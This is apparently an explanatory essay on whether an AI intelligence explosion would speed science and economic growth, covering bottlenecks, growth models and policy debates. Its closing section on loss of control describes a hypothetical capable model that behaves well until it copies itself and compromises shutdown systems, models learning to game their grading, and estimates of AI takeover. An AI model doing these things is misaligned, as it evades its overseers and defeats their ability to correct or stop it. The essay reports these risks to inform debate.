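If software progress levels off, slower loops could revive it. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold and then slows down. Progress picks up again, slowly at first, as AI designs better chips and robots build more factories. Leaving aside regulation and conflict, Davidson and colleagues put the chance that all the loops together could sustain acceleration at about 90%. Their main reason is that twice as many robots could build twice as many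 robots and factories, as long as raw materials did not run short. But each new factory would at first take years to build, so the first plateau could last a long time.

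## What repeated doubling would change in science and the economy

If AI matched humanity's total thinking and its output then doubled ten times, it would do 1,024 times as much thinking as everyone alive, or about 136 trillion hours a day. The ten doublings would take a decade at one a year, or ten months at one a month.

Little else would grow by the same factor. Laboratories would have no more instruments until someone built them, and a trial of a heart drug would still have to follow patients long enough to see who had a heart attack. A power station or high-tech factory takes one to three years to build even without permit delays, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Treaties take years to negotiate, and trust also grows slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some officials to ignore good advice from AI because they don't know the technology or don't like the advice.

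Even a short delay of this kind can cancel most of the gain. A research project might take 100 months, with 90 spent on thinking and 10 on an experiment that nobody can shorten. If the researchers think 1,024 times as fast, the thinking takes less than three days, but the project still takes just over 10 months. That makes the project 9.9 times as fast as before, and even faster thinking could not make it more than 10 times as fast.

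A whole field can run many projects side by side, so this limit does not apply to its total output. But a larger workforce duplicates more work and competes for the same equipment. If the pace of progress rises with the square root of effort, 1,024 times the effort gives 32 times the pace.

| Doublings | Thinking | Speed of a project with a fixed tenth | Pace of a field that follows the square root |
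|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 3 | 8-fold | 4.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 5 | 32-fold | 7.8-fold | 5.7-fold |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | 9.9-fold | 32-fold |

The first five doublings cut the project from 100 months to about 13, and the next five save less than three months more.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI would probably bring a century of technological progress within ten years of matching human researchers. They define a century of progress as what human researchers would achieve in 100 years if their number kept growing by 4% a year.

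Their calculation uses the Jones model with Bloom and colleagues' values for the American economy, λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. With those values, 4% more researchers each year improve technology by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. A century in a decade requires ten times that, or 12.5% a year. Because researchers duplicate one another's work, effort has to jump 21.5-fold to reach this pace. It then has to grow by 40% a year to keep up as ideas get harder to find. Over ten years the total increase is

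21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 620

A sudden jump is unrealistic, so they also calculate the steady growth that would do the same job, and get about one doubling a year. That is the ten doublings of the example above. (Solving their equation exactly gives about 80 years of progress for ten yearly doublings, a little short of a century.)

The supply of AI labour looks more than sufficient. After parity, it grows fivefold each year in the paper's cautious scenario, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which by the paper's estimate would bring more than 300 years of progress. One passage gives the increase as ten-billion-fold, but fivefold annual growth over ten years comes to only about ten-million-fold.

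So far the calculation treats research as pure thinking. To include laboratories and manual work, MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs a weight of 0.3, based on how American research spending divides between wages and everything else. If physical inputs don't grow at all, the initial jump in thinking has to be 80-fold instead of 21.5-fold, and later growth has to be about 43% faster. They therefore raise the total required increase in thinking to 10,000-fold, which is still a thousandth of the increase in the cautious scenario.

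This margin depends on a formula in which extra thinking can always make up for missing equipment, though less and less efficiently. If the two are complements, extra thinking can raise the pace only up to a limit. With the same weights and fixed physical inputs, that limit is below ten times the present pace if the elasticity of substitution σ is below about 0.72. Sustaining a tenfold pace for ten years would require a σ of at least 0.84. Nobody has measured σ for science as a whole, and some estimates for other industries are well below these values.

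MacAskill and Moorhouse report a related objection from the economist Phil Trammell in a footnote. Researchers may start with the work that is easiest to divide, so each addition to a large workforce would help less than the model assumes. If the pace of progress rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, having ten million times as many researchers raises the pace about 13-fold, and having 1,024 times as many raises it only about sixfold. Both numbers would be lower if ideas also became harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case is no longer clear on this assumption.

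There are three replies to the worry that physical limits would hold back progress. First, progress is averaged across fields, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and simulation even if medicine made none. Second, researchers with almost unlimited thinking could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing each experiment and analysing its results. Third, AI could have skills that no person has, such as expert knowledge of many fields at once. The second reply is the most persuasive, because people often run badly designed experiments. The first is weaker, because a century of progress in mathematics would be remarkable but would do little for a patient who needs a drug that is still in trials.

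Physical inputs might not stay fixed for long either. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that make more robots. If automated factories can copy themselves in two years and three quarters of them are doing so at any time, their number doubles about every two and a half years. Ten doublings would take about 25 years. Robots could multiply sooner. One that replaced a worker paid $50,000 a year and ran nearly around the clock might do $250,000 worth of work a year. After $25,000 in annual running costs, a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in less than six months.

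That calculation applies to the first robots, because wages for the same work would fall as more robots arrived. It also assumes that robots are as skilful as people. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person.

### Whether the economy would explode

Faster invention need not bring equally fast economic growth. In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled AI as a further stage of automation, both in producing goods and in searching for ideas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises their result as showing that AI that took over the search for ideas could in principle cause singular growth, but that the sectors hardest to improve would hold growth back. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, note that the 2017 model allows explosive growth if AI fully automates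 both kinds of work.

Trammell and Anton Korinek have reviewed the models that followed. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), they derive the conditions under which extensive automation would change the pattern of growth and workers' share of income. In a textbook case where people are still needed, with machines accounting for a third of costs and workers for the rest, doubling the number of machines raises output by about 26%. If machines can do every job, doubling them doubles output, and the extra output can pay for more machines. Growth then accelerates if the machines also keep improving.

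In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) thinks faster economic growth is distinctly possible but expects it to be slowed by "weak links", tasks that every product needs and that people still do. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included electrification, antibiotics, computers and the internet. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as one person could use in the 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide what to compute.

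Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), written by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, highlights two of the article's calculations. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would bring a useful but modest gain. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, which would amount to half of all economic inputs, GDP would rise by 19%.

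That second number is surprisingly small, and it depends heavily on how well tasks can replace one another. Suppose output of some tasks becomes unlimited while the other tasks stay as they are. If the unlimited tasks used to account for a share s of all costs, total output is multiplied by

1 ÷ (1 − s)^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Share of costs that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
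| 2% | 1.005-fold | 1.02-fold | 1.08-fold |
| 50% | 1.19-fold | 2-fold | 16-fold |
| 90% | 1.8-fold | 10-fold | 10,000-fold |

If AI took over half the economy's tasks, the formula gives a 19% rise in GDP when σ is 0.2, a doubling when σ is 0.5, and 16 times the original GDP when σ is 0.8. Output would rise further in every column if the people whose work AI took over moved to the remaining tasks.

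Jones and Tonetti simulate how automation might spread when automation produces ideas and ideas bring more automation. If AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes infinite in the model, but not until around 2060. In both cases growth speeds up slowly for decades and explodes only once machines have taken over the last tasks that hold back output.

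The paper is preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti built its history of automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines took over in which year, a step they call "heroic". The larger problem is that both simulations base their pace on past automation. Factory machines and earlier software each did a narrow range of tasks, while one AI model can already do parts of thousands of jobs.

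Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes a similar criticism. In the fastest scenario Jones considers, growth rises to 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly because automation would come earlier. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also traces the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. Economists see them as serious constraints on growth, while AI researchers and company heads expect AI to have large effects within decades or even years.

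The forecasts for the next ten years are much lower than any of these. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and a reply in which Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.7 points. After a decade, the economy would be about 1% more productive by the first estimate and about 7% by the second. Both estimates are for AI that has not reached parity, so they are little help in predicting what ten doublings after parity would do.

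GDP may also be a poor measure of the change. When something becomes almost free, its share of spending can shrink even as people use far more of it. Conversable Economist suggests that if AI research made several more decades of healthy life possible, those years might matter more to people than any effect on growth.

### What the long record of growth can show

Growth has held steady at about two per cent a year only since about 1870. Over a longer period, it has sped up enormously, as the shrinking doubling times of the human population show. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer reasoned that if larger populations have more ideas, the population's growth rate should have been proportional to its size for most of history, and he found that it roughly was. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another about 12,000 years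 ago. By 1500 the largest region, Eurasia and Africa together, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania.

Growth is hyperbolic when its rate rises in proportion to size, so this pattern would have led to a singularity if it had continued. It stopped in the 1960s, when population growth peaked. Richer families had fewer children, so more output no longer produced more people. AI could restore this feedback loop because a company can spend its revenue on chips to run more AI workers, while human workers take about 20 years to grow up.

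Robin Hanson argued in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) that the economy grew at a steady rate during each of three eras (hunting, farming and industry), and that each rate was roughly a hundred times the previous one. Another jump of that size would make the economy double in days or weeks.

The record shows that growth rates can rise a great deal and that 2% is not an upper limit, but it can't show when they will rise again. Hanson's pattern is based on two transitions between eras, and estimates of population or output thousands of years ago are partly guesswork. Kremer's and Hanson's curves both fit that data fairly well but imply different futures. Kremer's approaches a singularity smoothly, while Hanson's changes suddenly to a new steady rate.

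### The pace of people and organisations

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI's abilities. They published this position in November, when they announced a research organisation to study such bottlenecks.

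Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases rapidly. Others answer that AI may speed up drug discovery but not clinical trials, which take years because of safety risks and regulation. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the second view but object to ending the discussion there. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing and whether regulators could work differently. Such delays depend partly on human choices, so their length is hard to predict from the technology alone.

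Software gives an early measurement of the gap between work and results. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Releases probably lagged partly because people still have to review the code and decide what is worth releasing, which is also where Anthropic's engineers fell behind. Downloads may have lagged because people have no more time to use new programs than before.

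Counting releases may understate the benefit, because a release can contain more improvements than before, and companies may need years to reorganise around code that is easy to produce. Still, software has fewer physical obstacles than almost any other industry. If thinking turns into results this slowly in software, it will probably do so at least as slowly in medicine or construction.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that competition between countries would limit delays from regulation. If one country let robots build factories at full speed, it would soon have most of the world's industry, and others would feel pressure to follow. This argument is strong for chips, power stations and weapons, where a country loses by falling behind, but weaker for drugs, because a country that skips trials may poison its own patients.

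### Less time, wider gaps and the loss of control

Even if the benefits arrived slowly, a fast increase in AI's abilities could be dangerous. Jones argues that weak links delay the gains but may make some harms come sooner. A car needs every part to work, so breaking one part is enough to stop it. An AI that was superhuman at programming and ordinary at everything else could add little to GDP and still help someone break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

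Speed also leaves less time to notice and correct mistakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the project to build it begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within a day, their course "would have been quite different and filled with far more risks".

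The danger comes from technology speeding up while people don't. If the people of 1925 also thought ten times as fast, speeding up everything else by the same amount would change nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare the problem to a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help people use that time better, but somebody would have to decide whether to trust them.

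Accelerating growth also widens the gap between leaders and followers. Suppose two countries' economies grow along the same hyperbolic path, with doublings taking 12 months, then six, then three, and one country is a month behind the other. After a year the leader's economy is 8% larger. After 18 months it is 17% larger, and after 23 months it is twice the size of its rival's. If both economies instead doubled every year, the lead would stay at 6%. The follower could catch up once growth levelled off, unless the leader had already used its advantage to secure scarce minerals, key patents or military control.

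The largest risk is that people lose control of the AI. Today, human evaluators look for bad behaviour in a model, and developers train the model to stop. This no longer works when a model does things its evaluators can't understand. A company can withdraw a faulty model, but a more capable one might behave well until it had copied itself and compromised the systems meant to shut it down.

Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, warned in Toronto in November 2026 of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and that anyone who tried to stop them, including the American president, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

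An OpenAI board member puts the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026). In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance that AI will be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year at one in three, if nobody slows down. Together, the two estimates imply that an AI that powerful would take over in roughly three cases out of ten.

His main reason is the way companies train models. According to *Sock puppets* (Field, 2026), training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and models are learning to game the grading. Christiano expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current method has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control, so the hope is that AIs will find the solution during the intelligence explosion. A fast explosion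 would leave very little time for that.

Both probabilities are personal judgements, and the one-in-three figure requires AI research to speed up greatly within months. Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though it seemed to be strengthening. However, narrow progress in programming, hacking and AI research might be enough for the warning to hold, even without a century of progress in a decade or any change in economic growth.

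Economists can put a price on risks of this size. Jones values a life at $10 million, a common American figure. At that value, a person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per head, to avoid a 1% risk of death. For a risk spread over two decades, this comes to about 5% of GDP a year. That figure doesn't account for how much the spending would reduce the risk, which Jones treats separately. He considers spending of about $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of American GDP, easy to justify.

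Those who want to slow the explosion disagree about what to do now. Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence halfway through the explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested in 2025 that faster work on algorithms might make the world safer, because using up some of the easy gains before AI takes over the research would make the explosion less abrupt. That could help if the explosion is still years away, but there would be no time to spread out the gains if it came within a year, as Christiano thinks it could.
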